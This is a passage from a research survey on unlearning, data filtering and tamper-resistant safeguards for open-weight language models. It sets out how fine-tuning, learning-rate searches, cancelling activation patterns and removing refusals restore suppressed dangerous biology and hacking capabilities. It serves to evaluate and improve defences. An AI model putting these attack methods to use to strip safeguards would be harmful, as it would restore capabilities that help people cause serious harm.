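The researchers first apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, which only suppresses the unwanted capability. They then use the suppressed model as the teacher for a student model that has the same design but starts with random weights. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities over a large amount of ordinary text. Because the capability is suppressed in the teacher, these probabilities contain little of it for the student to learn, and the leftover knowledge stays in the teacher's weights. In the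 English and Korean experiment, some students relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen it, so they come close to passing the test for removal.

The result depends on how well unlearning worked on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the model treated with MaxEnt got 80% of additions and subtractions right and 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. The model treated with RMU got 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned multiplication and division faster.

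Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting over:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × suppressed weights + *αβ* × random noise

(This *α* is unrelated to the one in RMU.) If *α* is 0, nothing changes. If *α* and *β* are both 1, none of the old weights remain. At *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, plus or minus a little noise. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it works properly again. More damage makes the unwanted capability harder to recover but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, retraining the capability was as hard as in a model built from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method took 60% to 80% as much compute as building that model.

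The protection from distillation comes from the student's fresh or damaged weights, so most distillation onto an existing model would not provide it. DeepSeek, for example, made its smaller versions of R1 from existing Qwen and Llama models. Even if it had first removed some dangerous knowledge from R1, any such knowledge already in the Qwen and Llama weights would have stayed there.

### What the repairs cost

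| Method | Compute, relative to training from scratch | Unwanted text to identify | Model size in main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FADE | Very roughly 0.01% | A sample | 7 billion weights |
| Unlearn, damage, then distil | 60–80% at the strongest setting | About 0.01% of training data | 0.1 billion |
| Unlearn, then distil into random weights | About 100%, plus running the teacher | About 0.01% of training data | 0.1 billion |
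| Retrain on filtered data | 100%, plus 0.83% for the filter with its classifier | All of it, by automatic search | 6.9 billion |

The figure for K-FADE is an estimate. Its eight steps on a single GPU processed roughly 60 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for O'Brien and colleagues' models of about the same size. The true share is higher because the estimate leaves out the work of building and inverting the tables, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion.

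Filtering adds little to the work of training a new model, since it takes only 0.83% as much compute as the training itself. Its share of the actual cost was probably larger, because the filter occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half. Producing a filtered version of an existing model, however, requires repeating the whole training run. Outsiders usually also lack the original training data, because developers of open-weight models rarely publish it. Distillation avoids the need for that data, since any large body of ordinary text might work.

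By these figures, a small team could probably afford to use RMU or K-FADE on GLM-5.3. If the methods work on a model many times larger than any in these experiments, they would suppress the capability but not remove it. Removing it would cost most of what Z.ai spent on training the model from scratch, and the model is already ageing. Z.ai would do better to spend the money on filtering the data for its next model.

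### Which capabilities can be separated

All of these methods rely on someone being able to separate the dangerous capability from the model's other capabilities. Lee and colleagues' main example is close to ideal, because Korean and English texts are easy to tell apart and a model can do without one of the languages, but dangerous knowledge is rarely so easy to separate.

Biology is the most promising case. Thinking Machines Lab argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions made an experiment work. Nobody can deduce these from first principles, so a model has to learn them from particular documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' results support this. However, the protection is limited because knowledge contained in particular documents is easy to restore by pasting them into a prompt.

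Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. Fixing a bug requires finding it, and understanding why a program crashes is part of understanding how to exploit the crash. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, the model improved most at exploiting them. A developer could leave out manuals for attack tools, which WMDP's cyber questions partly cover, but a good programming model with internet access could read them when needed. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning in cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers.

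Chemistry may fall in between. Li and colleagues wrote exam questions on it but chose not to make the model unlearn it, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general ability.

How separable a capability is from the rest of the model also affects whether anyone will use the repaired version. Most people who run GLM-5.3 want it for programming, so they would have little reason to reject a version without virology knowledge. But a version that had really lost the ability to find flaws in software would be bad at programming, so they would keep the original.

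Thinking Machines Lab calls the matter "still an open research question" and gives two reasons for doubt. Dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge, and a model that reasons well enough may work out what the filter removed. The second concern is more serious for biology. O'Brien and colleagues' models are weak evidence against this concern, because they are small and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the biology questions. A better test would train filtered and unfiltered models at several much larger sizes and check whether the gap between them narrows as they get better at reasoning.

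## How easily fine-tuning restores a removed capability

Anyone who downloads an unlearned model can try to undo the unlearning by training the model further. If the model then answers questions about viruses correctly again, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along and the training made it usable, or the training text may have taught the subject from scratch. An attacker has no reason to care which happened, but someone choosing a repair does, because a better removal method could help in the first case by leaving less knowledge in the weights.

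A comparison with a model that never had the knowledge would settle the question, but someone has to train that second model. Lee and colleagues did so on a small scale for their Korean experiment. Nobody is likely to train a second GLM-5.3 without virology just for comparison. A defender can also make a model slow to train without removing any knowledge.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

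Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a method that doesn't need the second model. They start with unrelated facts that the model knows, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980). They make the model unlearn all of them, then fine-tune it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Because the facts are unrelated, the model can't infer the held-out ones from those it was fine-tuned on. If its score on the held-out facts goes up, those facts must still have been in the weights.

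The paper also defines exactly what it would mean for a fact to be gone. Let *Y* be the answer to a question and *U*(*θ*) the model's weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much someone could learn about one thing by examining the other. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the original weights. After perfect unlearning, the weights would give no clue as to which year was right.

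Deeb and Roger mainly used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They tried three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text the model should keep, and training on wrong answers. They tested each method on dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and WMDP. WMDP took the most preparation because many of its questions overlap. They removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions. Each experiment used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing.

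On all three collections, fine-tuning brought the score on the held-out facts back to at least 88% of the original model's after unlearning that lowered the score on material the model should keep by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied to the dates so heavily that the model could only guess at the material it was meant to keep, fine-tuning brought back most of the held-out dates.

Two controls make this result convincing. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned a model on four-fifths of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so training on some facts barely helps a model guess the others. They also built a model that certainly still had the knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The score on those birthdays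 fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on part of them quickly raised the score on the rest to 83%.

The one result in favour of unlearning also came from the invented birthdays. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the ordinary way, most of the held-out ones did not come back, except under RMU. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be less deeply embedded and so easier to erase. An early version of the paper reported the opposite result, until a reviewer's question led the researchers to discover that some of their invented people had two birthdays. Researchers sometimes test unlearning on made-up facts that they have just taught the model. These tests probably overstate how well the methods would work on a released model, whose dangerous knowledge mostly comes from its original training.

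Poor recovery of the held-out facts is harder to interpret than good recovery. The facts may be gone, or each may be hidden in a different place in the model, so that uncovering some does not uncover the others.

### The recovered fraction

The 88% is a ratio of two scores, which makes recovery look more complete than it is. A model that has recovered nothing can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so its ratio is well above zero. A better measure is how much of the lost score the fine-tuning wins back:

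recovered fraction = (*F* − *U*) / (*O* − *U*)

*O* is the original model's score, *U* is the score after unlearning, and *F* is the score after fine-tuning. The fraction is 0 if the fine-tuning restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, provide a real example. They took the published version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions and the treated one 29.9%. After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, the treated model scored 61.6%. That gives

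(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 = 0.92

The simple ratio of scores would be 0.96, but it would have been 0.46 even if the fine-tuning had recovered nothing. With these starting scores, a ratio of 88% corresponds to a recovered fraction of 0.78, which is still most of the knowledge but leaves more room for a better method to show an improvement.

The recovered fraction is unreliable when unlearning has barely lowered the score, because a few lucky guesses then change it a lot. Łucki and colleagues therefore concentrated on biology, because Zephyr's cybersecurity score had much less room to fall. The fraction can also exceed 1 if fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions that the original model got wrong.

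### Fine-tuning on the forgotten material

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU on Zephyr-7B with NPO and with ordinary refusal training on the same dangerous subjects. NPO is an unlearning method that adapts preference training by giving the model only examples of answers to avoid. The table gives scores on the biology questions, with recovered fractions in brackets.

| Treatment | Before fine-tuning | After 5 examples of forgotten material | After 10 harmless examples |
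|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% (0.94) | 61.6% (0.92) |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% (0.51) | 52.7% (0.66) |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% (0.81) | 57.0% (0.80) |

A model cannot learn the answers to 1,273 questions from five examples, so nearly all of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights. By this measure, RMU protected the model less well than refusal training did. NPO did better than either, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

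The researchers also recovered the knowledge missing from the RMU model without any training. They found the patterns that unlearning had added to the model's activations and cancelled them while the model was running. The biology score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score. Since the model had learned nothing new, it must have had all of that knowledge already.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested longer fine-tuning at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. It used nine versions of Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion weights, whose biology knowledge had been suppressed in different ways, and counted the steps each needed to score above 60% on WMDP biology. At the least effective rate, seven of the nine were still below 60% when the run ended after 510 steps. One of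 those seven, built to withstand tampering, had risen only from 29.0% to 30.7%. But at the most effective rate for each version, all nine passed 60%, after 20 to 66 steps on average.

A developer who tested only the least effective learning rate would have concluded that most of these methods worked. An attacker can try several rates because each run is short. A claim that an unlearned model resists fine-tuning therefore deserves little trust unless the people making it searched for the most effective learning rate.

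This experiment is weaker evidence about how much knowledge remained after unlearning. Rosati and colleagues gave the same training to a Llama model that had not undergone unlearning, and its score rose from 48.2% to above 60% in as few as ten steps. The training must have taught it some biology, or at least how to take the test. For the version treated with RMU, the recovered fraction was about 1.8, so much of the gain cannot be recovered knowledge. Still, someone with suitable training material could get a capable model from any of the nine.

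### Related and unrelated material

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on material that covered the test's subject but none of its answers, so their results show how much related material can restore. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design on Llama 3.1 in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. For RMU, the recovered fraction was 0.90 in cybersecurity, 0.88 for historical dates and 0.62 in biology. The lower biology figure may not reflect better unlearning, because their RMU treatment for biology cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, much more damage than Li and colleagues' version did to Zephyr.

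An attacker who knows part of a subject could fine-tune the model on related material to recover the rest. For example, fine-tuning on a few textbook facts about viruses could bring back other facts that no textbook contains.

Łucki and colleagues' results with ten harmless examples suggest that completely unrelated text works as well. An attacker would then not need a textbook, and nobody could spot the attempt by looking at the training data. With 1,000 such examples, all three of their treated models recovered fully. But "unrelated", the paper's own word, is somewhat too strong, because the examples came from the set of texts that the model was supposed to retain, which can include general biology. They contained none of the dangerous facts, but training on text about ordinary cells may be enough to restore the model's normal handling of biological text, which RMU disrupts.

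Other evidence is mixed. McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning on various datasets weakened the effect of K-FADE. Xiao and colleagues' explanation of relearning, described below, assumes that the new text shares its main patterns with the forgotten text. If this explanation is right, truly unrelated text should restore less of the removed capability.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, REPO, uses pairs of abusive and polite continuations of the same text. It trains the model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish abusive from polite continuations using the model's activations, while keeping the model's output on polite text close to what it was before training. They tried to restore the abusive behavior by fine-tuning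 on ten abusive examples or on 1,000 harmless ones, following Łucki and colleagues' design, and report that REPO resisted both better than earlier methods.

These results are compatible if recovery depends on the removal method as well as on the text. RMU disrupts the model whenever it detects a dangerous subject, and almost any further training seems able to weaken that reaction. REPO tries to erase the distinction that such a reaction would need. But Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested it on abusive language, in models with at most about 2 billion weights. Whether it would work on thousands of separate facts about viruses is unknown. For now, a developer who uses RMU or a similar method should assume that a customer's harmless fine-tuning may bring the knowledge back.

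### A method aimed at the weaker patterns

Xiao and colleagues propose an explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns so easily, and a method based on it. A model's activations vary as it processes different texts, and a standard statistical technique can split this variation into separate patterns. A few strong patterns, shared by many texts, account for most of the variation. Thousands of weak patterns (the "minor components") are more specific to particular texts. The researchers found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the strong patterns, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of those changes.

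Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive how much of the change to pattern *k* fine-tuning reverses after *T* steps:

reversed share ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*c σ*ₖ² *T*)

Here *σ*ₖ² is the pattern's variance and *c* is a constant. As an invented example, suppose that ten steps reverse 90% of the change to a strong pattern. For a pattern with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps reverse only about 2%, and reaching 90% takes 1,000 steps. Unlearning that changed only the weak patterns would therefore last longer.

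Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the strong patterns from the activations before calculating what the unlearning should change. It is an addition to an existing unlearning method. Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the output of certain parts of each layer as unlike the original output as possible. They also used CIR, an earlier technique by other researchers that filters shared patterns out of each adjustment to the weights. These are the recovered fractions on held-out facts, calculated from their scores:

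| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| RMU + MCU | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| MLP Breaking | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The last row shows a large improvement over Deeb and Roger's results. After the attempt to restore its biology knowledge, the model scored 26.4% on biology, barely better than guessing, and its general knowledge had dropped by less than a point. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU alone helps little.

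The table also overstates how much MCU adds to CIR in cybersecurity. Before fine-tuning, the model treated with MLP Breaking and CIR scored 20.2%, which is below chance, so part of its later rise was only a return to chance. The final scores, 37.2% without MCU and 31.6% with it, are a fairer comparison.

These are the most encouraging results so far for a repair that does not require rebuilding most of the model. The researchers also found that MCU helped on two other models of similar size, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. But the held-out design measures only whether the old knowledge can be uncovered. An attacker who has the relevant documents can still use them to teach the model. Rosati and colleagues' comparison also did not include MCU, which came out about three months later. An independent team should repeat their search for the best learning rate on a model treated with CIR and MCU before anyone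 relies on the combination.

### Distilled models

For distillation into damaged or fresh weights, Lee and colleagues measure resistance to relearning on a scale from ordinary unlearning to perfect data filtering:

robustness = (*P*ᵤ − *P*ₘ) / (*P*ᵤ − *P*𝒻)

Each *P* is a model's performance on the unwanted skill after someone has tried to retrain the model to regain it. *P*ᵤ is for a model with ordinary unlearning, *P*𝒻 is for a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and *P*ₘ is for the distilled model. If retraining brought the three models to 80%, 30% and 40% (invented figures), the robustness would be (80 − 40)/(80 − 30), or 0.8.

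When Lee and colleagues removed a model's Korean, replacing a fifth of each weight's value with noise (*α* = 0.2) was enough to make relearning noticeably slower. When they removed multiplication and division, robustness did not improve meaningfully until *α* reached about 0.55. This may be because arithmetic shares more of the model's workings with the skills it should keep. A developer therefore can't know in advance how much computing it will take to remove a given capability. Removing hacking would probably take a lot, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

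Even a robustness of 1 only equals that of perfect filtering. The best evidence on how well filtering out a dangerous subject withstands fine-tuning comes from O'Brien and colleagues' models.

### What restored knowledge to the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models about biological threats by fine-tuning them on text about the subject. The models showed "substantial resistance" for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as methods applied after training withstood in the same comparison. Earlier techniques had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

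This is a strong result, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to build the models. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each token), this fine-tuning would take a single modern GPU about nine hours and cost less than $20 at the hourly price implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. Failed attempts and less efficient code would raise the cost, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed that filtering stops a cheap attack, but a well-funded group could afford to train for far longer.

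In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning combined with documents in the prompt finally defeated the filtered models, even with circuit breaking added. Rosati and colleagues raised the score of the more strictly filtered of these models by fine-tuning alone. At one learning rate, it rose from 40.8% to only 47.6% in 510 steps, but at another it reached 61.8% in about 126 steps. The second result seems to contradict the figure of 10,000 steps, but the two teams may not have measured the same thing. The training cannot simply have restored what the filter removed, because the unfiltered model had reached only 50%.

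The most likely explanation is that Rosati and colleagues' training more closely resembled the test and taught the model how to answer this kind of question. O'Brien and colleagues trained on text about biological threats and used versions of the test that make shortcuts harder. Running both kinds of training against both versions of the test would show how much of the 61.8% reflects knowledge of biology. Even in Rosati and colleagues' experiment, the filtered model took about twice as many training steps as the most resistant suppressed model.

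### From exam questions to whole tasks

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and GLM-5.3 has more than 90 times as many. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so they may also relearn faster, but these experiments can't confirm that. Most also tested the models with multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning that restores a model's test score may not restore its ability to guide someone through weeks of laboratory work. A survey by Shankar and colleagues similarly finds that current benchmarks cannot establish that removed knowledge stays gone when someone tries to restore it.

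The held-out design is also hard to apply to hacking. It requires facts that are independent of each other, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it can't easily test a skill such as programming. Training a model on one kind of attack makes it better at others, so a higher score on held-out attacks wouldn't show whether the model had the skill before that training.

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used a much larger model and some longer tasks. It estimates how dangerous an attacker could make the released model, but does not test whether fine-tuning can restore a removed ability. OpenAI's researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as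 capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. It remained below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. Across four tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, its average score was similar to that of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time.

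Most of this improvement came from removing the refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The attacker mostly gained access to abilities the model already had and information that was already online. This is consistent with the unlearning experiments, where a little training uncovers a lot of existing ability.

The study also suggests that partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Yet the researchers found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. Half as many papers on a subject may still contain most of the important facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter could identify, which is probably why they got a much larger effect.

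The cybersecurity training had very little effect. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps together, it scored 0% without hints before and after training. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts against a copy of the software at home, but probably not against a live network without being noticed.

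The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI's researchers say they may have underestimated the worst case because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the documents that the filters had removed. They did not modify the competing open models, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison.

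The cybersecurity result is already out of date as a guide to other models. Within about a year, Z.ai had used further training to more than double GLM-5.2's scores at building attacks. Training on hacking does little for a model that can't manage its time or tools, but it could help here because the model Z.ai started from was much better than gpt-oss at long tasks.

A developer who relies on a worst-case test should repeat it as training methods improve, because attackers can apply new methods to weights that are already public. For unlearning, the most useful experiment would be to take a model as capable as GLM-5.3, suppress its ability to build attacks, give a well-funded team a month to restore that ability, and run Irregular's 13 intrusion scenarios before and after.

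## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

A little fine-tuning undoes both refusal training and ordinary unlearning. Since 2023, researchers have tried to build more resistant safeguards by preparing the weights so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or makes the model useless. The developer must do this before anyone downloads the weights.

### Tamper resistance as a curve

Researchers often describe a safeguard's resistance with one number, such as how harmful the model is after 500 steps of fine-tuning. A graph is more informative. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, plot what they call cost curves, which follow two quantities as the attacker's training budget *b* grows:

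*H*(*b*) = how harmful the model's answers are after that much training

*A*(*b*) = how well the model does on tests of general ability after the same training

An attacker succeeds at a given budget if *H* is high and *A* is still close to its starting value. Several research teams measure *H* with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to the person asking. Refusals and gibberish both score near 0.

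A defence that only delays an attacker moves the rise in *H* to a larger budget, while one that stops the attacker keeps *H* low, or lowers *A*, at every budget the attacker can afford. Nobody can test every budget, but the cost of training a comparable model from scratch is a natural upper limit, because an attacker who can pay that has no need to tamper with this one.

Suppose an undefended model becomes harmful after 50 steps and a defended one after 1,000 (these figures are invented). A test that ends at 500 steps would show excellent protection, while one that ends at 2,000 would show none, and both results would be correct. The defence makes the attack 20 times as expensive, which matters a great deal if the attack originally cost $10,000 but hardly at all if it cost 50 cents.

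### Two strategies and four templates

A tampered model is useful to an attacker only if it is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either. Of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, twelve mainly try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, a strategy the survey calls anchoring. The other three allow that learning but make the model lose its general ability in the process, which the survey calls self-destruction.

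The fifteen defences also fit four mathematical templates. Each template starts from ordinary safety training, which lowers a loss *L* that is small when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. In the formulas below, *θ* is the model's weights, and *α*, *β* and *λ* set how much each added term counts.

One template trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs it. Training lowers

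the largest value of *L*(*θ* + *δ*) over all disturbances *δ* up to a set size

plus an extra term for general ability. The model then has to refuse harmful requests across a whole neighbourhood of weights, not just at the exact weights that the developer releases. A defence called Vaccine disturbs the model's activations in this way. Another, VAA, disturbs the weights and concentrates on the safety examples that the model forgets most easily.

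Another template tries to remove whatever harmful training would build on:

*L*(*θ*) − *βL*ₕ(*θ*) + *αR*(*θ*)

*L*ₕ is the model's loss on harmful answers, so subtracting it rewards the model for predicting them badly. *R* is small when harmful text produces activations that look like random noise. RepNoise follows this template and resembles the unlearning method RMU.

The look-ahead template rehearses the attack:

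*L*(*θ*) + *λR*(*θ*′), where *θ*′ is the result of a simulated attack on *θ*

Here *R* is the attacked model's score, and the developer can choose what to reward. Booster penalises the model if one simulated step of harmful training makes it much better at the harmful task. CTRAP instead trains the model so that, after an attack, it answers ordinary conversation with an error message. Harmful training should therefore make the model useless.

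The coupling template ties harmful learning to a loss of ability without simulating an attack:

*L*(*θ*) + *C*(*θ*)

*C* is small when harmful and ordinary learning conflict. In a defence called SEAM, *C* depends on the angle between the change in the weights that would most improve harmful answers and the change that would most improve ordinary ones. SEAM tries to make these changes point in opposite directions, so that improving one kind of answer worsens the other. SDD gets a similar effect by training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. An attacker who trains away that behaviour should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

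With every template, the developer prepares for attacks only up to some limit, such as the size of a disturbance or the length of a simulation. An attacker can exceed that limit, and nobody is there after release to restore the protection. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predict that resistance will wear off with enough training. This is a good reason to doubt that the protection will last, but it doesn't prove that it will fail, since protection may carry over to attacks much longer than those the developer prepared for.

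### TAR, step by step

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a look-ahead defence, did seem to carry over in this way. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They began with an unlearning safeguard similar to RMU. Then they repeated the following cycle 750 times:

1. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning, drawn from a set of different attacks.
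2. At several points during the attack, measure how much the copy has recovered, and work out which changes to its weights would reduce that.
3. On harmless text, work out which changes would preserve the model's normal behaviour.
4. Apply both sets of changes to the model itself and discard the attacked copy.

In symbols, training lowers

*λ*₁ × average over simulated attacks of *P*(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ × *K*(*θ*)

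*P* is the penalty on the attack's outcome, and *K* is the term that preserves ability. *K* is the model's ordinary prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between its current activations on that text and its activations before the cycles began. RMU uses a similar distance for its retain set.

In the second step, the researchers calculate which changes to the attacked copy's weights would help, then make the same changes to the starting weights. This is an approximation, and it gets worse as the attack moves the weights further from where they started. Ideally, the researchers would calculate how each starting weight affects the result 64 training steps later, but that would take far too much computing for a model this size.

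The choice of penalty turned out to be crucial. An earlier method by other researchers simply maximised the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, while later steps went smoothly. They got much better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

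entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

With four possible tokens, entropy is 1.39 if each has a 25% probability, and only 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Because entropy has a maximum, a huge reward at one point in the attack can't make up for failure at the others. After enough cycles, the model's predictions on the forbidden subject stayed close to random throughout the simulated attack.

For refusals, the researchers used a different penalty, taken from preference training, which is small if the attacked copy still prefers refusing to complying.

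### TAR's own results

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average scores on the WMDP questions, with recovered fractions in brackets, calculated as in the previous section.

| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | Score on other subjects, undefended → TAR |
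|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% (0.86) | 28.1% → 35.2% (0.17) | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% (0.91) | 28.4% → 27.1% (−0.07) | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% (0.75) | 23.6% → 28.6% (0.22) | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, the attacks recovered most of what RMU had suppressed but very little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR was a large improvement on earlier methods, and its protection lasted for many more steps than the 64 used in the rehearsals. Honest users could still adapt the model. Fine-tuning it on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its dangerous biology score by only two.

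The averages overstate TAR's protection, however, because an attacker needs only one method that works. In biology, six of the 26 attacks raised the score above 50%, and the most effective raised it to 68%, almost the undefended model's score. TAR was also much weaker at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against an ordinary refusal-trained model.

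Tamirisa and colleagues could fix some of these weaknesses. When they added one more kind of attack to the rehearsals, the biology score after that kind of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows that rehearsal works, but that protection depends on the developer anticipating the attack.

The protection leaves honest users with a model that scores about 11 points lower on other subjects. When TAR kept the dangerous knowledge suppressed during an attack, the attacked model's general ability was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable when it happens to an attacker, but they warn that an honest user whose otherwise harmless training data includes some of the forbidden material could also end up with a poor model.

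### What changed when others ran the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the attacks on TAR and RepNoise, using the models that the defences' developers had published. Many of the original results depended on chance. Training examples are usually shuffled, but RepNoise's developers had turned shuffling off in their tests. When Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times, the most successful run often made the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended one.

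The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers had reported that two particular attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. When each attack was run with five different orderings, the best run of each scored above 60%. A real attacker can also repeat a failed run a few times and keep the best result. Small changes to the training software and settings made the attacks even more reliable.

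Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a bug in standard software, which had not varied the order as they instructed. Their tests had therefore used orderings that the model had already encountered in its rehearsals. After they fixed the bug, protection against a typical attack was consistent for 500 steps but varied considerably by 1,000. An early version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, while the published version claims hundreds.

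TAR was also the slowest to recover of the nine suppressed models that Rosati and colleagues compared, but it took only 66 training steps at the most effective learning rate. It therefore only briefly delays an attacker who tries several settings.

Qi and colleagues also found that, in the attacks TAR withstood, the first few training steps changed the weights so much that they probably broke the model. This fits Tamirisa and colleagues' remark that models had low general ability after attacks. TAR may therefore protect a model largely by making it break when attacked, although the survey lists it as an anchoring defence. The knowledge was still there, since fine-tuning on text that TAR was meant to leave unaffected brought most of it back.

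Some defences fail without any fine-tuning at all, as Qi and colleagues found with the first published version of TAR.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

A defence can look strong because its developers attacked it carelessly, so a fair comparison needs equally thorough attacks on every model. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the University of Waterloo's announcement, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful, excluding any that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth.

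For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences, and most of these did no better. TAR was the main exception, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but before any tampering it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from not following the required answer format. Since StrongREJECT scores how useful an answer is, part of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being less capable overall.

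The team also applied seven defences itself, each to three models. No defence resisted the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, roughly the score expected from guessing, and the models still became harmful after tampering.

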